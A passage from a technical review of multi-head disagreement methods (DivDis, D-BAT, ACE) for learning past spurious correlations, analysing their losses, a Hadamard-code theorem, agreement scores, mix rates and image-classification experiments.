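A network might not learn such a rule. The rule's output depends on the combination of ground and brightness, and a linear output layer can't compute it from a representation that encodes the two separately. Freezing the backbone therefore offers some protection, but DivDis normally trains the shared layers along with the heads, and those layers could learn the combination.

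### Using an unrelated feature

A head can also learn a real second feature that nobody wanted. Suppose every cow picture in the source data has a photo agency's watermark and no camel picture does, while in the target data the watermark appears at random.

| Target photograph | Ground head | Watermark head | Animal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand, with watermark | camel | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand, no watermark | camel | camel | cow |
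| Camel on grass, with watermark | cow | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass, no watermark | cow | camel | camel |

The watermark head fits the source labels with one simple rule and applies the same rule to the target data. This satisfies the training objective, but if there are only two heads, neither recognises the animal.

Daniels and colleagues concede that disagreement alone is not always enough, because heads may disagree using unrelated features as long as they still perform well on the source data. They suggest that penalising differences between the network's internal representations of source and target images might help. This should make it harder to tell which dataset an image came from, but it would be less likely to help with the watermark, which separates the two classes within the source data.

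The table below compares these heads on all three losses. Each head again assigns a probability of 0.9 to its predicted answer. Brightness and watermark are each evenly split and unrelated to animal and ground. ACE's target share is 0.5, divided equally between the two ways of disagreeing.

| What the second head does on target data | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT loss | ACE loss | Accuracy on the animal |
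|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the ground head | 0.222 | 1.715 | 4.816 | 50% |
| Recognises the animal | 0 | 0.957 | 0.421 | 100% |
| Reverses the ground head | 0.222 | 0.198 | 0.421 | 50% |
| Reverses it in bright pictures only | 0 | 0.957 | 0.421 | 50% |
| Detects the watermark | 0 | 0.957 | 0.421 | 50% |

All three losses penalize a plain copy, as designed, but none of them distinguishes the animal head from the brightness head or the watermark head.

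Daniels and colleagues describe this limit in terms of scoring rules. A loss is proper if no set of heads can score better than heads that match the true features, and strictly proper if every other set scores worse. They prove that the ACE loss is proper when the features conflict at least as often as its settings assume. They also point out that a loss that is not strictly proper can have equally good solutions arbitrarily far from the true features. Even ordinary training is proper, since all heads that fit the source labels score equally well.

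Measuring diversity in gradients or weights instead of answers doesn't remove the problem. Pagliardini and colleagues think the gradient penalty did poorly in their two-classifier test because two networks' gradients can be orthogonal in many ways while the networks encode the same information. They similarly object to comparing weights, since two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Heads can also blend two features instead of separating them, a failure that depends largely on the mix rate.

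### A long list of useless labellings

Each of these examples involves one badly chosen head, and disagreement alone can't guarantee that training a few more would solve the problem. The theorem of Benoit and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that N target images allow 2N − 1 labellings that are each correct on at most half the images, with any two agreeing on at most half.

The proof uses the Hadamard code, a list of strings of 0s and 1s that differ from one another in many places. Engineers use such codes to send messages over noisy channels. One way to build the list is by repeated doubling:

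1. Start with one image and two labellings, 0 and 1. They never agree.
2. Suppose that there is already a list of 2N labellings for N images, and that any two of them agree on at most half the images. For each labelling w, write down two longer ones: w followed by w again, and w followed by its reverse, with every 0 and 1 exchanged. This gives 4N labellings for 2N images.
3. Any two of the new labellings also agree on at most half the images. If both come from the same w, they agree throughout the first half and nowhere in the second. If they come from different labellings and both end in a repeat, or both end in a reverse, the number of agreements doubles along with the number of images. If one ends in a repeat and the other in a reverse, every agreement in the first half becomes a disagreement in the second and vice versa, so they agree on exactly half.
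4. Pick any labelling on the list and find the images where it differs from the truth. Exchange 0 and 1 for those images in every labelling. This doesn't change where any two labellings agree, and the chosen labelling is now the truth. Remove it. The 2N − 1 labellings that remain each agree with the truth on at most half the images.

For two images, the doubling gives the labelings 00, 01, 11 and 10. For four images, it gives 0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1111, 1100, 1010 and 1001. If the true labeling is 0000, step 4 only has to remove that labeling.

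The four digits in each labelling stand for the photographs in the order cow on grass, cow on sand, camel on grass, camel on sand. The truth is written as 0000 and each 1 marks a mistake, so the seven labellings can be translated back into cows and camels.

| Labelling | Correct out of 4 | Rule that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 2 | "Cow" when animal and ground match |
| 0011 | 2 | Always "cow" |
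| 0110 | 2 | Go by the ground |
| 1111 | 0 | Go by the animal, reversed |
| 1010 | 2 | "Camel" when animal and ground match |
| 1100 | 2 | Always "camel" |
| 1001 | 2 | Go by the ground, reversed |

Three pairs disagree on all four photographs: 0101 and 1010, 0011 and 1100, and 0110 and 1001. Every other pair agrees on exactly two.

DivDis would penalize labellings that are exact opposites, but this rules out only some of the labellings. When the true classes are balanced and N is at least 4, one can arrange the construction so that N − 2 of the labellings are independent of one another, use both answers equally often, and are each correct on half the images. For the four photographs, these two labellings are "go by the ground" and "cow when animal and ground match". Both parts of the DivDis loss are zero for this pair.

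Benoit and colleagues state the theorem for any number of images N, which is slightly too general. The doubling construction works only when N is a power of two, and the claim is false for some other sizes. With three images, for example, at most three labellings meet the conditions, but the formula gives five. Mathematicians know Hadamard codes for many other multiples of four, so dropping a few images usually brings a dataset to a size that works. For 4,096 target images, 8,191 labellings meet the conditions. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for more than two classes. When the number of classes q is prime and N is a power of q, there are qN − 1 labellings such that any two agree on at most 1/q of the images and none is correct on more than 1/q.

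A more important limitation is that the theorem doesn't constrain how a head treats target images that resemble source images. In the table, only "go by the ground" is right about both the cow on grass and the camel on sand, the two combinations that the source labels cover. A head can produce one of the other six only if it treats a new photograph of at least one of these combinations differently from the labelled ones. A sufficiently flexible network can do this, but training won't necessarily make it do so.

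### Do trained heads find noise or structure?

Training favours labellings that follow rules the network can easily learn, and most arbitrary labellings follow no such rule. Benoit and colleagues agree, and read their theorem as showing that heads need some bias towards the right labelling as well as diversity. They then tested whether the labellings that D-BAT and DivDis find are learnable.

Their measure is the agreement score, which Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, had used to study which labellings suit neural networks. To compute it for a labelling τ, one trains two networks on the same images with the labels τ, starting from different random weights, and counts how often they give the same answer on images that neither has seen:

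$$\mathrm{AS}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{w_1,w_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(x;w_1)=f(x;w_2)\big]$$

Here w₁ and w₂ are the trained weights of the two networks, f(x; w) is the answer a network with weights w gives for the unseen image x, and the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. If the labels follow a learnable rule, both networks tend to learn it and agree on new images. If the labels are random, each network memorises them differently and agreement falls towards 0.5. Computing the score doesn't require true labels for the unseen images. A high score is necessary for reliable generalisation but doesn't guarantee it, since two networks can agree on a wrong answer.

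Atanov and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for the comparison. They split the ten classes into two groups of five in 20 ways and compared these labellings with 20 random ones. The class-based labellings scored clearly higher with all three network types tested.

Benoit and colleagues used one of these five-against-five divisions as the intended labelling. As the spurious labelling, they used a learnable one found by Atanov and colleagues that had nothing to do with the classes. The two labellings matched on every source image and were unrelated on the target images. Benoit and colleagues trained D-BAT and DivDis from scratch, then labelled the source and target images with a head's predictions. They trained fresh networks on those labels and measured how often these networks agreed on held-out images.

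| Network | True labelling: agreement score | D-BAT: agreement score | DivDis: agreement score | D-BAT: accuracy | DivDis: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 60.1% | 57.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| Vision transformer | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 59.2% | 57.7% |

For comparison, a labelling with true labels on the source images and random ones on the target images scored 0.63 with the ResNet. The heads had clearly learned something more regular, but they identified the intended classes only 56% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With the perceptron and the transformer, the heads' labellings were more learnable than the true one.

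So the reply to the theorem is right that training steers heads away from arbitrary labellings, but in this experiment it didn't steer them to the intended one. The cause is unlikely to be a tell-tale difference between the datasets, such as a different camera, because source and target images both came from CIFAR-10.

A high agreement score can rule out memorised noise, but it doesn't show that a head has learned a feature a person would recognise. Reversing a labelling doesn't change its score, so a head that had partly inverted the spurious feature could also score highly. Atanov and colleagues found that even the labels produced by a network with random, untrained weights scored about 0.85, as high as the class-based labellings.

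Results on Waterbirds were similar. Without pretraining, the D-BAT and DivDis labellings had agreement scores of 0.89 and 0.91, against 0.84 for the true labelling and 0.55 for the partly random one. D-BAT and DivDis had worst-group accuracies of only 25.3% and 28.9%, though both rose considerably with a pretrained network.

### Why so many labellings are learnable

Atanov and colleagues' method searches automatically for learnable labellings. One network assigns labels to the images. Two other networks train on those labels for 50 steps, and the method then adjusts the first network so that the other two agree more often on new images. A second term in the objective favours labellings that differ from one another, because without it repeated searches tended to find the same ones.

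To find many labellings at once, they trained a network to spread the images evenly over the surface of a sphere in 32 dimensions, arranged so that any flat cut through the centre would divide them into two learnable classes. Cuts at right angles to one another gave 32 labellings of CIFAR-10 with high agreement scores. Their average similarity was 0.51, where similarity is the share of images on which two labellings match, after reversing one if that increases the match, so the minimum is 0.5. These labellings are therefore almost as different from one another as those in the Hadamard code, but networks can learn them.

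Some of the 32 appear to follow colour, with blue skies and water in one class and orange images in the other. The search could not produce a close match for most of the class-based labellings. Atanov and colleagues suggest that human categories are a small part of what networks can learn, and that finding more of these categories requires extra constraints, such as features from a suitable pretrained network.

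In their clearest example of a learnable but meaningless labelling, which they designed by hand, the label is 1 if the green value of a single pixel at a fixed position is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The agreement score was about 0.98, and a trained network labelled new images with 96% accuracy. Accuracy stayed almost the same when they replaced all the other pixels with noise, and fell to 50% when they randomised that pixel. A person looking at the two classes would probably see no difference between them.

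Networks may also prefer such labellings to the intended one. Atanov and colleagues took pairs of labellings from a set of ten discovered and four class-based ones, trained networks on images where the two labellings coincided, and tested them on images where they conflicted. The networks generally followed the labelling with the higher agreement score, but followed neither consistently when the scores were close. In another test, the task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and the competing labelling came from a network with random weights. Accuracy fell to 42%, from 94% on an ordinary split of the data.

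Pagliardini and colleagues hope that the best classifier is among the few simplest ones that fit the source data, even if it isn't the very simplest. The CIFAR-10 results show that this hope can fail, because the intended labelling can have several equally learnable competitors, and a second head could find one of those instead. Which labellings compete also depends on the network. Agreement scores for a ResNet and a multilayer perceptron had a correlation of 0.8 across the class-based labellings alone, but this dropped to 0.17 when Atanov and colleagues added the labellings discovered with the ResNet.

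*Task Discovery* doesn't establish how many learnable labellings would fit a given set of source labels. A labelling unrelated to the intended one matches it on only about half of a broad collection of images, so ordinary source data would rule it out. If five such labellings were also unrelated to one another, all five would match the intended one on about 1 image in 32, or roughly 1,560 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A source dataset would have to be small or very selective to be consistent with many of them. But source data rules out these labellings only if heads apply one rule to both datasets. A head that can tell the datasets apart may follow the source labels on one and any learnable labelling on the other.

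## How often must the features come apart in the unlabelled data?

Training can produce the wrong second head even if there is no watermark, camera tint or other stray feature, and each head can use only the animal and the ground. Each disagreement loss is lowest at a particular amount of disagreement, and the animal and ground heads disagree by that amount only at certain mix rates. At other mix rates, a head that blends the two features, or reverses one of them, can have a lower disagreement loss than the animal head.

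### How much disagreement each loss rewards

The D-BAT loss is lowest when the heads give opposite answers on every target photograph, which the animal and ground heads do only at a mix rate of 1. The DivDis loss is lowest when the heads' answers are independent. If cows and camels are equally common, and so are grass and sand, the animal and ground heads are independent only at a mix rate of 0.5, because independent answers then differ on half the photographs.

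Suppose ten of 100 target photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and the other 90 show cows on grass or camels on sand. If the first head classifies by ground and the second by animal, they disagree on those ten. To reach the lowest D-BAT loss, the second head would also have to disagree with the first on the other 90. For DivDis, it would have to disagree on 40 of the 90. The ground head labels all 90 correctly, so every extra disagreement is a mistake by the second head.

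The table gives the losses of the correct pair, one animal head and one ground head, at different mix rates. As in the earlier calculations, each head gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9.

| Mix rate | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.138 | 1.563 |
| 0.25 | 0.052 | 1.336 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.957 |
| 0.75 | 0.052 | 0.578 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.198 |

Daniels and colleagues proved the general version. Some pair of heads can bring either loss down to zero, so a loss is proper, in the sense defined earlier, only if the true features reach zero as well. For D-BAT this happens only at a mix rate of 1. For DivDis it depends on how common each class is. Let a be the share of target photographs that show a cow, b the share that show grass, and m the mix rate. The share showing a cow on grass is then (a + b − m)/2. Independence requires this to equal ab, which gives

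$$m^*=a(1-b)+(1-a)b$$

With a = b = 0.5, m* is 0.5. If 80% of the photographs show cows and 80% show grass, it is 0.32.

Real datasets can be further from balance than that. In the version of CelebA-CC that Daniels and colleagues built, hair colour is the intended feature and gender the spurious one. At a mix rate of 0.5, dark-haired women make up 49% of the target images and blond men 1%, and the two features would be independent at a mix rate of 0.59. That independence rate changes with the composition of the data. It is 0.40 when the true mix rate is 0.1, 0.75 when the true rate is 0.75, and 0.96 when the true rate is 1. DivDis therefore meets its condition on this dataset at 0.75 and nearly meets it at 1. But at a rate of 1 almost every target image shows a dark-haired woman, so both features are close to constant and independence is little evidence that the heads have separated them.

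Features also disagree more often when there are more classes. With q equally common classes and random pairing, two features give different labels on 1 − 1/q of the examples. For the ten coloured digits this is 0.9, which is close to D-BAT's ideal and probably helps explain why D-BAT did so well on them.

These proofs cover only the disagreement loss. The full objective also uses the source labels, which can rule out a head with a lower disagreement loss. Training may therefore go wrong at a mix rate where a loss is not proper, and how wrong depends on the available heads and the weight α.

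### DivDis on a square

Benoit and colleagues analysed the simplest DivDis experiment, in which points lie on a square running from −1 to 1 in each direction. The intended boundary is the vertical line through the centre, and the spurious one is the horizontal line. The two boundaries give the same labels in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, which hold the source points, and different labels in the other two.

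They fixed the first head at the horizontal boundary and trained only the second. This sequential version of DivDis copies D-BAT's training order, so that any difference between the methods comes from the loss. The second head is also a straight line through the centre. To fit the source labels it has to run through the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, somewhere between vertical and horizontal. Let θ be the angle by which it leans away from the vertical, and suppose that the target points in the conflicting quadrants are evenly spread. The angle then follows from counting the target points on which the heads agree:

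1. In the source quadrants, which hold a share 1 − m of the target points, the heads always agree.
2. In the upper-right quadrant, the leaning line cuts off a triangle next to the vertical axis. The triangle has height 1 and base tan θ, so its area is (tan θ)/2 of a quadrant with area 1. Inside it, the second head gives the same answer as the first, which is the wrong one. The lower-left quadrant contains a matching triangle.
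3. Both heads use the two answers equally often, so they are independent if they agree on exactly half of the target points.

Together these give

$$(1-m)+m\,\frac{\tan\theta}{2}=\frac12\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \theta=\arctan\frac{2m-1}{m}$$

Benoit and colleagues write the same angle in terms of the spurious ratio, 1 − m. The second head makes errors only in the two triangles, so its error rate on test points spread evenly over the whole square is (tan θ)/4, or (2m − 1)/(4m).

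| Mix rate | Lean from the true boundary | Accuracy on the whole square | Accuracy where the features conflict | Accuracy on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 18° | 92% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 34° | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 42° | 78% | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 45° | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy on the whole square understates the failure. At a mix rate of 1, the second head is no better than chance on the examples that matter, where the two features conflict. This is unavoidable because the true labels there are the opposite of the first head's answers, so a head that is independent of the first head is also independent of the true labels. The boundary at this mix rate is the diagonal that Pagliardini and colleagues found when they compared the two losses.

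The proof covers only the sequential version, since the two heads of ordinary DivDis both change during training and affect each other. Benoit and colleagues tested ordinary DivDis experimentally, with 500 source points and 5,000 target points. The heads recovered both boundaries at a mix rate of 0.5, but neither found the true boundary at a mix rate of 1.

The formula stops working when the mix rate is below 0.5, because more than half of the target points then lie in the source quadrants, where any two heads that fit the labels must agree. The second head can be independent of the first only if its boundary leans the other way, into the source quadrants, and misclassifies some of the points there. At these mix rates, DivDis has the same kind of conflict with the source labels that D-BAT has at any mix rate below 1.

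### When D-BAT contradicts the labels

On the same square, D-BAT finds the true boundary, which is vertical, at a mix rate of 1. As the mix rate falls to 0.5, D-BAT's boundary turns 90 degrees past the true one, until it is horizontal again with the answers reversed. The sequential DivDis boundary turns in the same direction over the same range, but it starts 45 degrees short of the true boundary and reaches it at 0.5.

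This happens because a growing number of target points resemble source points, and on each of them D-BAT penalises the second head for giving the answer that the labels support. The small neural network that Benoit and colleagues trained with D-BAT already misclassified source points at a mix rate of 0.75, before the data were balanced.

How soon the reversal happens depends on α, and the earlier calculation with cows and camels extends to other mix rates. Compared with the animal head, the head that reverses the ground classifier has an average source loss that is 2.20 higher. Its D-BAT loss is lower by 1.52 on each target photograph where animal and ground agree, and these are a share 1 − m of the total. The reversed head therefore has the lower total when

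$$\alpha>\frac{2.20}{1.52\,(1-m)}\approx\frac{1.45}{1-m}$$

This threshold is 2.9 at a mix rate of 0.5, 5.8 at 0.75 and 14.5 at 0.9. At a mix rate of 1, the reversed head never has the lowest loss, whatever the weight. With a weight of 5, which Benoit and colleagues used on the image pairs, it has the lowest loss at any mix rate below about 0.71. With weights of 1 or less, which Pagliardini and colleagues used, it never does, and the animal head still has a lower loss than a copy of the ground head. By this calculation, D-BAT with a small weight could work on balanced data.

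### Tests on images

Benoit and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST-CIFAR, where each image pairs a digit with a vehicle. They set the mix rate of the target data by reversing the source pairing in a chosen share of the images, so that zeros appeared with trucks and ones with cars. They trained LeNet networks and measured how accurately the best head classified the vehicle in test images where digit and vehicle were unrelated.

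D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. A method lost up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates. All of them fell to chance as the mix rate approached 0, because no method can beat chance when the target data no longer separate the features. Results were similar for the pairs of digits and clothing.

Benoit and colleagues tried to repair a poor match by changing α. They picked the best weight for each mix rate using labelled, balanced validation images, but D-BAT was still best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Larger weights also generally gave higher accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, in which reversing the ground head becomes worthwhile only when the weight is large, so the threshold for α is at best part of the explanation for D-BAT's losses on images.

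The original D-BAT results also suggest some caution, because Pagliardini and colleagues still reached 73% on the vehicles and 95% on the clothing at a mix rate of 0.5. A rate of 0.5 is clearly not the best for D-BAT, but the method can recover the harder feature there.

The effect is much smaller on photographs of faces. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods on a version of CelebA-CC in which hair colour is the intended feature and gender the spurious one, a different pair of attributes from the four in the DivDis paper. They report spurious ratios, which the table converts to mix rates. The accuracies are averages over the test set.

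| Mix rate | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again does better at its predicted mix rate, by 1.8 points for D-BAT and 1.3 for DivDis. These gaps are larger than the spread between runs, which was at most 0.3 points at those two mix rates, but they would rarely be a reason to choose one method over the other. D-BAT doesn't lead even at a mix rate of 1, where the theory favours it most. Having some target images that break the correlation matters far more on this dataset, adding 8 to 13 points compared with having none.

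Benoit and colleagues read the CelebA-CC results as confirmation that the pattern extends to larger and more realistic data. The effect goes in the same direction there, but it is smaller. The rarity of blond men may be one reason. If Benoit and colleagues' target images were as lopsided as those of Daniels and colleagues, hair colour and gender would be nearly independent at both mix rates, so moving between the rates would do little harm to DivDis's performance. Accuracy in the smallest group may also have changed more than the average. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

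Benoit and colleagues suggest remedying this by collecting target data with a mix rate that suits the loss, or by combining the two losses in proportions based on an estimate of the mix rate.

### ACE makes the amount of disagreement a setting

ACE, which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, takes a different route. The user states a lower bound on the mix rate, and the loss rewards disagreement on only that share of the target images. With two heads and two classes, one training step works as follows:

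1. Both heads make predictions for a batch of target images. The image experiments used batches of 64.
2. For each image, ACE multiplies the first head's probability of "cow" by the second head's probability of "camel". The product is the probability that the heads disagree in that direction. It does the same for "camel" and "cow".
3. It ranks the images by each product and selects the top k in each direction, where k is the batch size times the lower bound for that direction, rounded down. If the bound is 0.5 and each direction gets half of it, k is 16.
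4. It treats the selected images as if they carried the disagreeing labels, and trains both heads to predict those labels with confidence.
5. It ignores the other images, on which the heads may agree or disagree without any penalty.

If p₁ and p₂ are the two heads' probabilities of "cow", T₁₀ is the set of images selected for "cow" and "camel", and T₀₁ is the set selected for "camel" and "cow", the loss is

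$$L_{\mathrm{ACE}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in T_{10}}\big[-\log p_1(x)-\log(1-p_2(x))\big]+\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in T_{01}}\big[-\log(1-p_1(x))-\log p_2(x)\big]$$

This is a form of self-training, in which a model's own predictions become its training labels, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. At the start of training the heads have learned little, and their most likely disagreements may be meaningless. ACE therefore begins with a bound of zero and raises it by the same amount each epoch (one pass through the training data).

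The most important difference between ACE and DivDis is that ACE rewards confidence. Suppose the target data contains four photographs, two of camels on grass and two of cows on sand, so that the mix rate is 1. The first head classifies the photographs by the ground. The table compares three possible second heads. The undecided head gives "cow" a probability of 0.5 for every photograph. The split head classifies one camel and one cow correctly and classifies the other two photographs by the ground.

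| Second head | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT loss | ACE loss, bound 0.5 | ACE loss, bound 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the animal | 0.222 | 0.198 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.693 | 1.597 | 1.597 |
| Split | 0 | 0.957 | 0.421 | 2.619 |

DivDis scores both wrong heads, the undecided one and the split one, above the animal head because each is independent of the ground head. ACE penalises the undecided head at either bound. It penalises the split head only when the bound is 1, because the two photographs that head gets right are enough to meet a bound of 0.5.

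To handle such cases, Daniels and colleagues also assume that examples form clusters, with few examples between them. Photographs of camels on grass would form one cluster and cows on sand another. A boundary that depends on both animal and ground has to cut through a cluster, and a typical network is uncertain about examples near its boundary. It can be confident about a whole cluster only if the boundary runs through a gap between clusters, as it does when the head uses only one feature.

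Their toy dataset fits this assumption closely. It has a tight cluster at the centre of each quadrant of the square, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The diagonal boundary that DivDis favours at a mix rate of 1 passes through the middle of two of these clusters, so a head with that boundary must give uncertain predictions for them unless its predictions change very sharply. The argument would not apply to the square that Benoit and colleagues analysed, because its points are spread evenly and leave no gaps. For photographs, how well it applies depends on whether the network's representation separates cows on sand from other images. A flexible network could also split a cluster confidently by using another attribute, such as brightness.

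### The condition on the lower bound

Daniels and colleagues prove that the ACE loss is proper if and only if the lower bound for each direction of disagreement is no higher than the true share of images with that disagreement. Heads that match the true features with certainty rank every genuine conflict above every other image. If there are at least k conflicts in a direction, the top k are all genuine and the loss is zero. If there are fewer, the top k include an image on which the disagreeing labels are wrong, so the true heads incur a loss.

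If 100 target photographs include 15 camels on grass and 10 cows on sand, the mix rate is 0.25. A quota of 10 in each direction satisfies the condition, but a quota of 12 fails because there are only 10 cows on sand, even though the two quotas add up to 24 and there are 25 mixed photographs.

In CelebA-CC at a mix rate of 0.5, only 1% of the images show blond men, but a bound of 0.5 split equally between the two directions would require 25%. Daniels and colleagues therefore used a combined loss for datasets with uneven classes, with a single bound for both directions.

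If the bound is higher than the true mix rate, heads that use the true features can meet it only by changing their answers on images where the features agree. In the running example, with both heads 90% confident and a bound of 0.5, the ACE loss of the correct pair is 0.421 at any mix rate of 0.5 or more, but rises to 2.619 at a mix rate of 0.25 and 3.937 at 0.1. If the bound is too low, the correct pair is still among the best solutions, but more incorrect pairs match it. With a bound of 0.1 and a mix rate of 1, for example, the second head could copy the ground head on 90% of the target images. A useful bound is therefore below the true mix rate but close to it, and that rate is hard to estimate without target labels.

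### Six datasets at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on six datasets: the toy clusters, the two kinds of image pair, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-class version of MultiNLI-CC. The spurious correlation was complete in the source data of all six. Every method had two heads, and the researchers scored both features, with three random seeds for each setting. They ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5.

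Two of the paper's six authors list Aligned AI as their affiliation. The company partly funded the work, and a patent on the method is pending, so some of those involved had a commercial interest in a good result.

ACE beat the earlier methods when its lower bound on the mix rate held and was fairly close to the true rate. The performance of DivDis and D-BAT varied with the mix rate as the proofs predict. This agrees with what Benoit and colleagues found on image pairs and extends it to more datasets.

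ACE's lead depends on the bound, though, and ACE with a poor bound can do worse than DivDis. On ordinary Waterbirds, where the target mix rate is 0.5, ACE reached a worst-group accuracy of 53.9% with a bound of 0.1 and 70.9% with a bound of 0.5, against 67.7% for DivDis. The 53.9% figure varied by about 13 points between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but accuracy on the background was also 17 points lower with the bound of 0.1 than with the bound of 0.5.

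A bound that was too high did less damage than the theory suggests. On Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the text dataset, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy across all the mix rates, including 0.1 and 0.25, where the bound was false and the loss was not proper. The gradual increase in the bound during training is probably part of the reason. When Daniels and colleagues removed the gradual increase, this version of ACE did substantially worse at low mix rates, while the version with a bound of 0.1 changed only modestly. Early in training the bound is below the true mix rate, so the heads can learn separate features before the bound becomes too high.

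Unexpectedly, DivDis's heads were more accurate on the intended feature than on the spurious one on both Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, even though the labels fit both features equally well and ordinary training favours the spurious one. DivDis's loss doesn't distinguish between the features either, so something else about the data or the training must favour the intended ones, bird type and hair colour. Scores for the intended feature alone would therefore overstate how well DivDis had separated the two.

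Some details of the comparison may have put D-BAT at a disadvantage. D-BAT trains one model at a time, so Daniels and colleagues gave each model half the batch size and half the training epochs. They also tuned the weight of every method's disagreement loss at each dataset's default mix rate, usually close to 0.5, and used the same weight at the other mix rates. They report that the best weights changed little with the mix rate in early experiments. However, a mix rate of 0.5 exactly suits DivDis on balanced data and one of the ACE settings, but suits D-BAT poorly.

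Unlike the other methods, ACE also requires choosing whether to bound the two directions of disagreement separately or together. Separate bounds worked better on the three balanced datasets, and the combined bound worked better on the three unbalanced ones, with a significant difference in performance. The headline results use the better version for each group of datasets. Someone with unlabelled images would have to choose without knowing how many conflicts of each kind the images contain.

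## Do more heads help, and can the training settings be chosen without target labels?

Nearly every experiment so far has used two heads. If two heads often settle on the wrong features, the obvious remedy is to train more of them. This has worked in small artificial problems but not yet on photographs. The other settings, especially the weight on the disagreement loss, are hard to choose because the examples that would show which value is best have no labels.

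### Twenty boundaries on a square

Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads with DivDis on the square described earlier, where the source points fill two opposite quadrants. Together the heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the source labels, from vertical through diagonal to horizontal.

The heads spread out because training penalizes mutual information, and a few exact copies add more of it than many slightly dependent pairs do. Suppose there are four completely certain heads and the target points are evenly spread. If two heads use the vertical boundary and two use the horizontal one, the total mutual information over the six pairs is 1.39, all of it from the two pairs of copies. Placing the boundaries at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees instead lowers the total to about 0.82.

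In this problem, however, a single angle describes each boundary that fits, so 20 evenly spaced heads leave gaps of less than five degrees. Images offer many more ways to separate two classes, far too many for 20 heads to cover.

Extra heads also helped when a dataset had more than two known features. On a toy task with three informative inputs, DivDis heads came much closer to using one input each than independently trained models did. On the four-image collages, going from two heads to four raised accuracy on the three harder images, both at the original size and when Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height. On the larger collages, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 73.0% on house numbers and from 61.8% to 69.2% on clothing, but only from 51.7% to 52.7% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Lee and colleagues call using the correct number of heads "crucial", but this advice is hard to follow without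 knowing how many features the data contain.

### From two heads to five on photographs

Benoit and colleagues tried two to five heads on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home. For each method and dataset, they used the second-best pretrained network to see whether more heads could make up for a weaker starting point. The figures below are worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracies for Office-Home.

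| Dataset and method | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis, best head | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, best model so far | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, newest model only | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| Office-Home, DivDis, best head | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, best model so far | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
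| Office-Home, D-BAT, newest model only | 61.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% |

The DivDis changes on Waterbirds-CC mean little, since the two-head score varied by about 10 points between runs. On Office-Home, the decline of nearly three points is larger than the spread between runs. A decline is possible because all DivDis heads share one network and train together, so adding a head can make the others worse.

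D-BAT's best score cannot fall in this way, because the method trains its models one after another and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The second model is still available after the fifth is added, so the flat line at 57.1% means only that no later model did better. On its own, each of the three later models scored about 12 points below the second.

Using the true labels to pick the best head should favour larger sets, since the best of five heads will tend to score higher than the best of two by chance alone. The lack of gain despite that advantage is fairly strong evidence against adding heads in these settings.

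### Why a third head has little room

With two classes, at least two of any three heads must predict the same class for a given image, so at most two of the three pairs can disagree. With 64 heads, at most 1,024 of the 2,016 pairs, or 51%, can disagree.

This is a problem for D-BAT, whose loss is lowest when every pair of models disagrees. Suppose the first model has learned the ground, the second has learned the animal, and a third is in training. On a photograph of a cow on sand, the first two give "cow" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If the third model also gives 0.1 or 0.9, its average disagreement loss is 0.957. If it gives 0.5, the loss is 0.693. The loss therefore favors a third model that is undecided on photographs where the features conflict. On a photograph of a cow on grass, where the first two models agree, the loss pushes the third to contradict both of them and the source label.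 The poor scores of the later Waterbirds-CC models fit this account, although the second model, with a worst-group accuracy of 57%, had not cleanly separated the bird from the background either. Office-Home has 65 classes, so several models can all disagree with one another, and its later models all scored within about a point of the second.

DivDis trains its heads to make independent predictions, which three heads can do only if they have a third feature to use. Suppose the first two heads use the animal and the ground. A third head that fits the source labels must predict "cow" for a cow on grass and "camel" for a camel on sand, so only its predictions on the two mixed photographs can vary. When all four kinds of photograph are equally common and the heads are certain, copying either existing head gives a total mutual information of 0.69 with the first two. Predicting "cow" on both mixed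 photographs, or "camel" on both, gives 0.43, plus a penalty of 0.13 (before weighting) for using one answer too often. With a small enough penalty weight, the best third head therefore blends the two features, unless it finds something else in the image, such as a watermark.

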